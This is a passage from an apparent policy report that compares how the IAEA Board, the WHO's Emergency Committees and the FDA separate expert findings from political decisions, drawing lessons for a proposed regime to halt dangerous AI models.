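Under Article XII.C of the agency's founding Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance with a country's safeguards agreement to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff. The Director General must send the report to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board must call on the country to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" (quoted in Carlson, 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). It must also report the non-compliance to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

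The Board can suspend the agency's technical help to the country and ask for equipment back, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The Board decides by a majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. In the Security Council, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto sanctions. So before the UN can force a country to halt its nuclear work, the inspectors have to establish the facts, the Board has to find the country in non-compliance, and all five permanent members of the Council have to let the measure pass.

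The agency's staff may not even ask for a halt on their own authority. Safeguards rules from 1965, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, forbid the agency to ask a country to stop building or running a main nuclear facility "except by explicit decision of the Board". MIRI's draft treaty borrows the structure of a council of states above a technical staff, but it lets the staff order a pause before the council decides.

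### Who makes the determination

The Statute is ambiguous about who formally determines that a country is not complying. It makes inspectors responsible for determining compliance, but two sentences later it refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds". If the inspectors' conclusion is final, the Board has to pass the case on, so referral under Article XII.C is almost automatic. If the Board has to make its own finding, its member governments can read a damning report and still decline to find non-compliance.

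In practice the Board decides whether a state is in non-compliance. Findlay writes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) that the agency's staff decided in 2003 that they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" every time. In their reports on Iran, they wrote of "failures" and "breaches" instead. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, approves, because governments then have to take responsibility for the accusation and the staff can keep their reputation for neutral technical work. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, reads the Statute more literally. In *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* (2009), he describes a process that begins when inspectors report non-compliance, by that name, to the Director General.

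The member states have not agreed on a definition of noncompliance either. Carlson finds this surprising, since a finding of noncompliance can lead to a country's referral to the Security Council. He proposes defining it as a *material breach*, a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose, which would exclude late paperwork and honest mistakes. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle the marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not damning. The word "greatly" in the Sanders–Casar bill also leaves marginal cases unsettled.

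Avoiding the word did not keep the staff out of politics. In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, but that there was so far "no evidence" linking it to a weapons programme. John Bolton, a senior official at the US State Department, called that conclusion impossible to believe. The phrase "no proof" would have conveyed more suspicion on the same facts.

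### When inspectors cannot rule out a bomb

Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon in a country that has promised not to build one. The diplomats who negotiated the agency's standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s knew this, so they set a lower standard of proof in paragraph 19. It allows the Board to report a country if the agency cannot verify that the country has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Diverting material means using it for a forbidden purpose, whether or not the country declared the material.

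Paragraph 19 prevents a government from escaping a finding simply by hiding the evidence. But inspectors can never be certain that a country has hidden nothing, so if any doubt were enough, the Board could report any country. The paragraph therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided, and to give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to offer more. Carlson adds that the Board needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and cannot treat an unexplained purpose as proof. But if a country refuses to cooperate, the Board does not have to decide whether it has diverted anything, because the refusal is itself a serious breach.

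An AI law could copy this rule. If Tamarack's maker refused the testers access, the minister could order a halt without showing that the model was a superintelligence. However, the right to "every reasonable opportunity" lets a government stall by repeatedly offering partial answers.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the word "may" lets the Board find a country non-compliant without reporting it. Carlson argues that it does not, citing a history of the negotiations written by American participants. In his reading, "may" lets the Board act on suspicion, but once the Board has found non-compliance, it must report it.

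### The six findings before 2025

Carlson lists six countries that the Board reported for non-compliance before 2025. He dates Iran's case to 2006, when the Board reported it to the Security Council, but the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005.

| Country | Finding | What inspectors had learned | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Iraq had a secret enrichment programme | Condemned Iraq, which was already under sanctions |
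| Romania | 1992 | The fallen Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated plutonium | Nothing; the Board had reported the case for information |
| North Korea | April 1993 | It seemed to have more plutonium than it had declared, and it refused a special inspection | Called on it to comply; imposed sanctions only in 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 | It had run a secret weapons programme, which it had just given up | Welcomed Libya's decision |
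| Iran | September 2005 | It had hidden enrichment and other work for 18 years | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December |
| Syria | June 2011 | A building that Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a reactor | Nothing |

The Board acted fastest when the country could not or did not want to resist. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Board made its finding about two months after the first post-war inspection. Libya had confessed, and the Board took less than three months. Romania's new government had invited the inspectors to investigate its predecessor's actions.

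A quick finding did not stop North Korea from getting a nuclear bomb. The IAEA's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement less than a year after the first inspections, but China opposed sanctions and the Security Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

Later evidence supported the inspectors' judgement on Syria. The Board had adopted the finding in 2011 by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half its members supported it, and Russia and China voted against. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and accepted the finding only after 15 years and a change of government. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the new authorities led inspectors to the site and to a second location, and Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, described the building as a nearly complete reactor (Hürriyet Daily News,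 *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The Board took Syria's non-compliance off its agenda on 9 September 2026 (Jairoudieh, 2026, *IAEA board removes Syria nuclear non-compliance item from agenda*).

### Iran, South Korea and Egypt

In June 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it was kept. The Board found Iran in non-compliance about 27 months later, on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. It then waited more than four months to report Iran to the Security Council.

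Most of the delay was deliberate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for much of this time. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.) The finding came after Iran restarted part of its nuclear work in August 2005. Iran had also let inspectors use wider powers under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which it applied voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006, the month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council (IAEA, 2025). The delay therefore allowed more than two years of better inspections, which ended because the Board reported Iran.

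South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a smaller amount of uranium in 2000, some of it nearly to weapons grade. Egypt's undeclared material and experiments came before the Board between 2005 and 2008. Carlson writes that the Board considered both countries' breaches very serious, but it found neither country in non-compliance.

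These decisions are defensible. A country may fail to declare something because it is building a bomb, or because its officials are badly trained and are not told what its scientists are doing. Carlson thinks poor training, weak oversight and misunderstandings explain the failures to declare in South Korea and Egypt. The Board could reasonably conclude that neither country was diverting material, whereas Iran had hidden a much larger programme and misled inspectors about it.

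South Korea's scientists had separated several times as much plutonium as Romania's, but of the two countries, the Board found only Romania in non-compliance. Romania's new leaders had no reason to mind a finding against a dictator they had overthrown, while South Korea lobbied hard to avoid one and had powerful allies on the Board. The Board has no published test that would explain the difference. Goldschmidt thinks the Board set bad precedents by not finding South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. It could have done so and reported both to the Security Council for information only, as it had with Romania and Libya.

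### June 2025

On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board a report on uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared places in Iran. The agency had been asking about them since 2019, and the Board had passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution that followed, summarises Grossi's conclusions. Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran had stored leftover material or contaminated equipment until 2018 and then removed it, and Grossi did not know where it had gone. He was also seriously concerned that Iran was rapidly accumulating highly enriched uranium, which no other country without nuclear weapons was producing. He could not give an assurance that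 Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful until Iran helped to resolve these questions.

Grossi's report also concluded, more reassuringly, that the agency had no credible indications of a continuing secret programme like the old one. The two conclusions are compatible, because if a country has scrubbed its sites and given false explanations, an inspector may have no sign of a present weapons programme and still be unable to rule one out. Whether readers find the report reassuring or alarming depends on whether they want evidence of a bomb before acting or proof that there is none. The Board's resolution quoted Grossi's statement that he could not give an assurance, but left out his finding that there were no credible indications of a programme.

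The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, which the Board adopted on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote (*UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). The Board gave three legal grounds. It found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 were non-compliance under Article XII.C. It invoked paragraph 19 because the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing. It also relied on a separate article of the IAEA's Statute, which obliges the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Iran called the resolution political and said it would open a new enrichment site and improve the centrifuges at Fordow, its underground plant (DW).

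Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so the vote did not lead Israel to plan the attack, but it may have made the attack easier to justify.

On 17 June, while the bombing continued, Grossi told CNN that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that this came too late. He accused Grossi of obscuring the truth in a biased report that Western governments had used to obtain the resolution and Israel had then used as a pretext for war. Grossi had put much the same conclusion in the report as he gave CNN. But he had known for years how governments would use his words, and he might have given the reassuring conclusion more prominence.

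### What happened to the inspections

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president approved the law a week later, according to UN News (2025). Among other reasons, Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). In September 2025 Grossi and Iran agreed on how to restart inspections. In another resolution in November, the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium. This prompted Iran to cancel the September agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

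On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections have barely continued since. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential agency report from November, which confirmed that inspectors had still not visited the bombed sites. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons need. Grossi has said Iran could make up to ten bombs with it. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. They also do not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

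In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors saw only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The four Western powers told the Board that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argues that holding Iran responsible for the lost inspections reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

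The bombing probably contributed far more to the end of the inspections than the Board's vote did, since Iran had not expelled the inspectors after any of the five earlier resolutions. But the cancellation of the agreement in 2025 resembles the end of wider inspections in 2006. Both times the Board acted against Iran, and Iran retaliated by giving the inspectors less access, although the inspectors had not made the decision.

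### Fifteen months to send a report

Article XII.C requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. In June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant but put off the report, promising to decide later on its "timing and content". A year later, in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board recalled the finding, regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy it, and put off the report again. That resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

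The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). The Board had the same members as in June, so two countries that abstained then seem to have voted in favour this time. When the four Western powers introduced the resolution, they called the report a "mandatory obligation" and listed every meeting at which the Board had put it off. They said of the inspectors: "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same" (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). The same four powers had drafted the 2025 resolution that first postponed the report.

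Grossi addressed the Security Council on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any new sanctions. They could also have vetoed sanctions in 2025, so the Board's delay probably changed the outcome less than its length suggests.

UN sanctions on Iran had already returned a year earlier by another route. The Security Council had suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, but any of the deal's remaining members could complain that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and a veto could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. This was an automatic consequence of the kind described earlier, except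 that three governments triggered it instead of the inspectors. It took only 30 days because the deal was designed so that a veto would help restore sanctions rather than block them. It did not settle the argument, because Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions legally returned.

### Did the Board protect the inspectors' credibility?

Iran did not spare the inspectors its anger, as supporters of separate bodies would expect it to do at least in part because governments on the Board apply the label. Baghaei blamed Grossi's report for the resolution, Iran's parliament punished the whole agency, and the hard-line newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi's execution. In September 2026 Najafi called the Board's latest resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence, impartiality and credibility (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). If he is right about how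 people see it, the Board's politics can discredit the inspectors' work as well as protect it.

Countries that were not accused have been more selective in their criticism. In September, Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision to report Iran had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). They objected to what the Board did with the inspectors' work, and could do so without denying that the uranium particles existed. Both sides have also cited Grossi when it suited them. Western governments used his report to justify the finding, and opponents of the war pointed to his remark that he had no proof of an effort to build a weapon.

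The agency's record on Iraq is better evidence of its independence. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that after three months of inspections he had no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, the agency's largest funder, was preparing to invade, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived it. Vice-President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within two weeks. Searches after the war showed that ElBaradei had been right. He had kept to his finding under pressure from the agency's most powerful member. The agency's credibility was supposed to get members to accept its findings, but the United States did not accept this one at the time.

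The Board's role therefore seems to help inspectors mostly with governments that have less at stake. We can't know how these disputes would have gone if one body had both inspected and decided, and Iran might have treated inspectors who could order a halt even worse. Still, a company whose model the testers found dangerous would be in Iran's position rather than Burkina Faso's, and separating testing from the decision to halt might not do much to win it over.

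### Goldschmidt's automatic rules and Findlay's discretion

The Board's record on speed is harder to defend. Iran was responsible for part of the six years between the first questions about its particles and the 2025 finding, because it withheld answers that inspectors would have needed however the inspection system was designed. But the Board chose the 15-month delay that followed and most of the 27-month delay in 2003–05. Developers would release several generations of AI models during delays that long.

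Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to set more of the consequences in advance. He proposed general resolutions, binding on all states, that would apply whenever the agency found a country in non-compliance. That country would have to give inspectors wider access than its safeguards agreement allows and suspend enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). The permanent members would have to agree to the resolutions before they knew which country would be next, so Russia and China would have no particular ally to protect.

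The proposal's weakness is that it would attach heavier consequences to a finding of non-compliance. The Board was reluctant to call South Korea non-compliant when the only certain consequence was a report to the UN Security Council. If the finding had also required laboratories to shut down, more members would probably have voted against it, much as American officials declined to call Egypt's coup a coup. The proposal's rule on wider access is more promising. It would place little burden on an innocent country and would give inspectors more information when the Board most needs it. A country at war could still refuse to admit inspectors, as Iran has, whatever the resolution required.

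Findlay argues that nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic". None of the cases he studied followed the straightforward path in the Statute, and each caused political controversy. He wants the agency to keep room for diplomacy and for solutions that its founders did not foresee. Libya supports his view, because a harsh, automatic response to its confession would have discouraged other governments from confessing. But he recommends that the agency publish its annual report on how well each country has complied with its safeguards agreement, so that outsiders could see which failures the Board had chosen to overlook.

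Discretion also lets the Board pressure a state by threatening a finding. In September 2003 it gave Iran until the end of October to answer the inspectors' questions. Ten days before the deadline, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment. Once the Board has made the finding, it can no longer threaten to make it. In 2025 it tried to keep some pressure on Iran by holding back the report, but it set no deadline. Iran could ignore each postponement because nothing happened when the meetings ended.

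The Board could accept a timetable and still use its own judgement. It could be required to vote on non-compliance within 90 days of any report that a country had failed to declare nuclear material, and to publish its reasons if it made no finding. South Korea might still have avoided a finding of non-compliance, but other countries would have known why. After a finding, the report to the Security Council could go out automatically on a fixed date unless a majority voted to delay it. The Board postponed its report on Iran by resolution in June 2025, and again in November by not voting to send it. Under this rule, about 18 governments would have had to vote openly for each delay and explain what they expected Iran to do with the time.

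## The WHO: a committee advises and the Director-General declares

At the WHO, the UN's health agency, the Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, with advice from a committee of experts. Governments don't vote on that decision, whereas those on the IAEA's Board can postpone an unwelcome finding. Once the Director-General has decided, each government chooses what to do about the outbreak.

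The International Health Regulations set out the procedure. The WHO's member states rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, and they bind nearly every country. The regulations define a *public health emergency of international concern* as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Directors-General have declared nine such emergencies since 2009.

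### How an outbreak becomes an emergency

Once a country assesses an outbreak as a possible emergency, it has 24 hours to tell the WHO. The WHO can follow up reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, but it must try to verify them with the country before it acts.

If the Director-General thinks an emergency is occurring, Article 12 requires him to consult the affected country. If the country agrees, he asks an Emergency Committee what he should recommend to governments. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must consult the committee before deciding whether there is an emergency. The country can put its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto his decision.

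Under Article 48, the Director-General picks the committee from a roster of experts, and at least one member should be the affected country's nominee. Under Article 49, he makes the "final determination". He must consider, in no set order of priority, the committee's advice, the country's information, the scientific evidence, the risks to health, travel and trade, and a flowchart in an annex to the Regulations.

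After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces Article 15, under which these recommendations expire after three months unless he extends them. They are not binding, so a government can ignore them. It can also go further and restrict travel if it has scientific grounds and notifies the WHO.

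So the formal determination belongs to one official, whom the member states appoint for five years, while governments keep the decisions that cost money.

### Ebola in 2018 and 2019

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) announced an Ebola outbreak in its eastern province of North Kivu on 1 August 2018. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, convened a committee 77 days later. According to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018), the members were deeply concerned but thought he should not declare an emergency yet.

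The committee met again on 12 April 2019 and gave the same answer, almost unanimously according to its chair, Robert Steffen. In October the members had advised that an emergency "should not be declared at this time". In April, according to WHO (2019), they considered that the outbreak "does not constitute" one. The wording had changed from advice about what to do to a finding about whether the outbreak met a definition.

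The virus reached Uganda in June, and on 14 June the committee advised against a declaration for the third time. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, presented its conclusions at WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). The members accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread to more countries, but did not think formal recommendations would improve the response. Aavitsland said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because frightened governments might close their borders.

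A month later doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of perhaps two million people on the Rwandan border. The committee recommended a declaration on 17 July, and Tedros made one that day. "It is time for the world to take notice," he said, according to PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), a news release from the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The outbreak had grown from just over 200 cases at the committee's first meeting to more than 2,500. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* dates the end of the emergency to 26 June 2020, by which time 2,287 people had died.

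### COVID-19 in January 2020

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Tedros convened a committee on 22 January, and its members split about evenly on whether he should declare an emergency. They met again the next day at his request and were still divided. Several thought it was too early because the Regulations allowed only a yes or a no. The committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, and Tedros did not yet declare an emergency.

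The WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 on 23 January to 7,818 on 30 January, and the virus had begun to spread from person to person in four countries outside China. Nearly every committee member now supported a declaration, and Tedros made it that day.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, reviewed these events in 2021. It concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's division may have delayed the declaration by about a week. But the panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration, so an extra week's warning might have made little difference.

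### Mpox in 2022 and 2024

Mpox, then called monkeypox, began spreading widely outside Africa in May 2022. A committee advised against a declaration on 23 June, when 47 countries had reported about 3,000 cases. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, when there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. He was the first Director-General to do so without a committee's support.

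Many people concluded that Tedros had overruled his advisers, but the WHO says the committee had not reached a consensus, so he had no advice to overrule. Tedros said that the nine-to-six split was very close and that he had acted as a tie-breaker.

The Regulations give the WHO some support. They provide for the Emergency Committee to give its "views" and do not mention a vote, whereas the Review Committee, which advises on changes to the Regulations, must decide by majority. But the Emergency Committee's nine-to-six split was not a tie. In June the committee had called its advice a consensus although a few members disagreed, and no rule specifies how much dissent a consensus allows. It is fair to say that Tedros rejected the majority's opinion, though the majority had no legal authority over him.

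The Director-General waited in January 2020, when the committee was evenly split, but under the same rules he declared an emergency in 2022 although a majority of members opposed it. The criticism he received over COVID-19 may have made him bolder, and a different Director-General might have waited.

Members who favoured a declaration had expected the disease to spread widely, and those against had pointed out that it was seldom severe. When Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported more than 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. Those figures were consistent with both arguments, so they did not show who had been right.

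The decision on mpox in 2024 was much easier. A newer strain was spreading from the DRC into countries that had not reported mpox before. The committee met on 14 August and unanimously recommended a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. But the DRC had already recorded more than 14,000 suspected cases in 2023, so the WHO acted quickly only once it had decided to convene a committee.

### The 2024 amendments

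In June 2024 the WHO's member states amended the Regulations, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. To qualify, a communicable disease must already be an international emergency and meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely within and between several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
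- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General also determines this higher level by the same procedure, and his recommendations still do not bind anyone. The higher level could matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO members adopted in May 2025. That treaty doesn't have its own process for declaring an emergency, so the Director-General's determination would automatically trigger some duties for the countries that join.

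The states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency. Members of the COVID-19 committee had wanted an alert like this so that they could raise concern without having to choose between an emergency and nothing. Adding only a higher level does not help a committee that is unsure whether an outbreak is an emergency.

The amended Regulations also address the committee's credibility by requiring the Director-General to send governments its membership and views, and the evidence behind his recommendations. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the WHO had kept most of its advisers' names secret to protect them from lobbying. When the disease proved milder than feared, critics accused advisers with ties to drug companies of exaggerating the danger. An outside review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

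### Ebola in 2026

The Director-General made the first declaration under the amended rules before any committee had met. On 15 May 2026, according to WHO (2026), the DRC announced an outbreak after a laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola disease, in eight samples. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day. Tedros consulted both governments and declared an emergency on 17 May. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening a committee.

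WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out his reasons. The DRC's Ituri province had only eight confirmed cases, but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two infected travellers with no apparent link to each other had reached Kampala, Uganda. Tedros inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported. He also determined that it was not a pandemic emergency, but the declaration does not specify which of the conditions the outbreak failed to meet.

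The Director-General relied on the part of Article 12 that applies when the affected countries agree, which requires him to ask the committee only about recommendations. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider when he determines whether there is an emergency, and the committee had not yet given any. A critic could therefore argue that he skipped a step. This matters little in practice here, because the committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) confirms.

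The 2024 amendments changed the wording of this provision only slightly. If the DRC's government had agreed, Tedros could have argued for using the same route in 2018.

The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. Three months later nearly 5,000 people had caught the disease and more than 2,300 had died, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread* (2026). "It had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up," Tedros told the committee. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths. Tedros extended the emergency the next day on the committee's advice, as WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports. Later that month WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations, calling for better security and faster research.

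The 2018–20 epidemic, in which the declaration came much more slowly, caused about 3,500 cases in all. That doesn't make quick declarations useless, because doctors had an effective vaccine against the earlier virus but no approved one against Bundibugyo, which had also spread for some time before anyone detected it. The comparison suggests that the date of a declaration matters less than how early people find the outbreak and what they can do about it.

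### Did the committees cause the delays?

The table shows the time between the first committee meeting and the declaration for the cases above and for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014.

| Emergency | First meeting | Committee's advice | Declaration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 6 August 2014 | For | 8 August 2014 | 2 days |
| Ebola, DRC | 17 October 2018 | Against three times, then for | 17 July 2019 | 273 days |
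| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | Divided, then for | 30 January 2020 | 8 days |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | Against, then nine to six against | 23 July 2022 | 30 days |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | For | 14 August 2024 | Same day |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 19 May 2026 | For | 17 May 2026 | Declared 2 days before the meeting |

Consulting a committee takes little time. The teleconference that led to the 2019 declaration lasted four and a half hours, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). If Tedros had waited for the committee in 2026, he would have lost two days. Long delays came when the members opposed a declaration and he followed their advice, as he did for nine months in 2018–19.

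The Director-General decides when to convene a committee, so the committee can't be blamed for delays before it meets. In the West African epidemic, the delay came from the WHO's leadership. The WHO announced the epidemic on 23 March 2014, but Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene a committee until August. Its members backed a declaration at their first meeting. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents in which senior WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger African governments and damage their economies.

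A committee can also be right to wait. WHO has convened committees on yellow fever, the respiratory disease MERS and an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Équateur province. None led to a declaration, and none of those outbreaks became a global crisis. Counting only the days before a declaration leaves out the false alarms that committees prevented.

### What the members took into account

The committee's reasoning in June 2019 is hard to reconcile with its task. Its members accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and might spread internationally. The remaining criterion was whether it might require a coordinated international response. But they asked whether a declaration would improve the response already under way, and whether governments would react badly.

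These are sensible questions, but they concern the effects of declaring an emergency rather than whether one exists. In 2020, Lucia Mullen and colleagues examined the committees' published statements and found that members had applied the criteria inconsistently. The mpox committee of July 2022 also discussed whether a declaration would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the patients. Some members who favoured a declaration argued that there was a moral duty to use every available tool.

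The Regulations' stated purpose includes avoiding unnecessary interference with trade and travel, and the Director-General must consider the risk of such interference. A defender of the committees could cite these provisions to justify weighing trade and travel. However, the flowchart in the annex treats a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason for a country to report an outbreak to the WHO, while in 2019 the committee treated the same risk as a reason not to declare an emergency.

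Neither the experts nor the Director-General they advised could close a border, but what the experts expected governments to do still affected their advice on whether to declare an emergency. Separating the finding from the decisions about how to respond therefore did not stop the harm those decisions could do from influencing the finding, as supporters of separate bodies hope it will. AI testers might hesitate to call a system superintelligent for the same reason.

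The WHO could reduce the problem by asking the members separately whether the outbreak meets each criterion and whether a declaration would do more good than harm, and by publishing both answers. In June 2019 the committee could then have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Tedros would have had to decide openly whether fear of border closures justified not declaring an emergency.

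### What governments did after a declaration

Governments often react to declarations in ways the WHO advises against. In 2014 it recommended against a general ban on travel or trade with the West African countries where Ebola was spreading. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later found that nearly a third of the countries they studied had imposed stricter measures than it recommended. On 30 January 2020 Tedros advised against unnecessary restrictions on travel to and from China. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been there.

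The WHO was blunter in 2026, urging countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. Within days the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis by Reza Khabook. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Khabook considers such blanket restrictions hard to reconcile with the Regulations, which require measures to be proportionate. The 2019 committee had feared this kind of reaction, and the 2026 restrictions suggest its prediction was reasonable, even if it should not have affected the finding.

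Declarations can also bring help. A week after the 2019 declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the Ebola response in the DRC. The DRC received its first mpox vaccines 22 days after the August 2024 declaration. In 2026 the EU provided €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. Uganda postponed an annual religious celebration that can attract two million people. It is hard to tell how much of this the declarations caused, since governments and donors were also watching the outbreaks grow.

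Funding can matter more than an emergency declaration. Khabook describes how the United States had cancelled about 80 per cent of its foreign aid agency's global health awards, which ended the jobs of thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks. American officials learned of the 2026 epidemic only after it had crossed a border, and even a quick declaration could not recover the time already lost.

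Some governments are also suspicious of the WHO, even though they can disregard all its recommendations. Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven did so mainly because they needed their parliaments' approval first, but Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections, chiefly that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. A declaration can have influence inside a country even though it isn't binding. Khabook cites research on COVID-19 which found that governments routinely invoked the WHO's declaration in emergency decrees, and that courts considered it when they judged whether restrictions were lawful. A government that wanted to keep its schools and shops open might reasonably have worried that its opponents would use the declaration against it.

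## The FDA: outside advisers vote and the agency decides

The FDA's own doctors and statisticians examine the evidence on a new drug, and its officials decide whether the company may sell it. In some difficult cases, the agency also asks outside experts to debate the evidence and vote in public, which gives it an outside check. The WHO's Director-General also consults outsiders, but in private.

### How an advisory committee works

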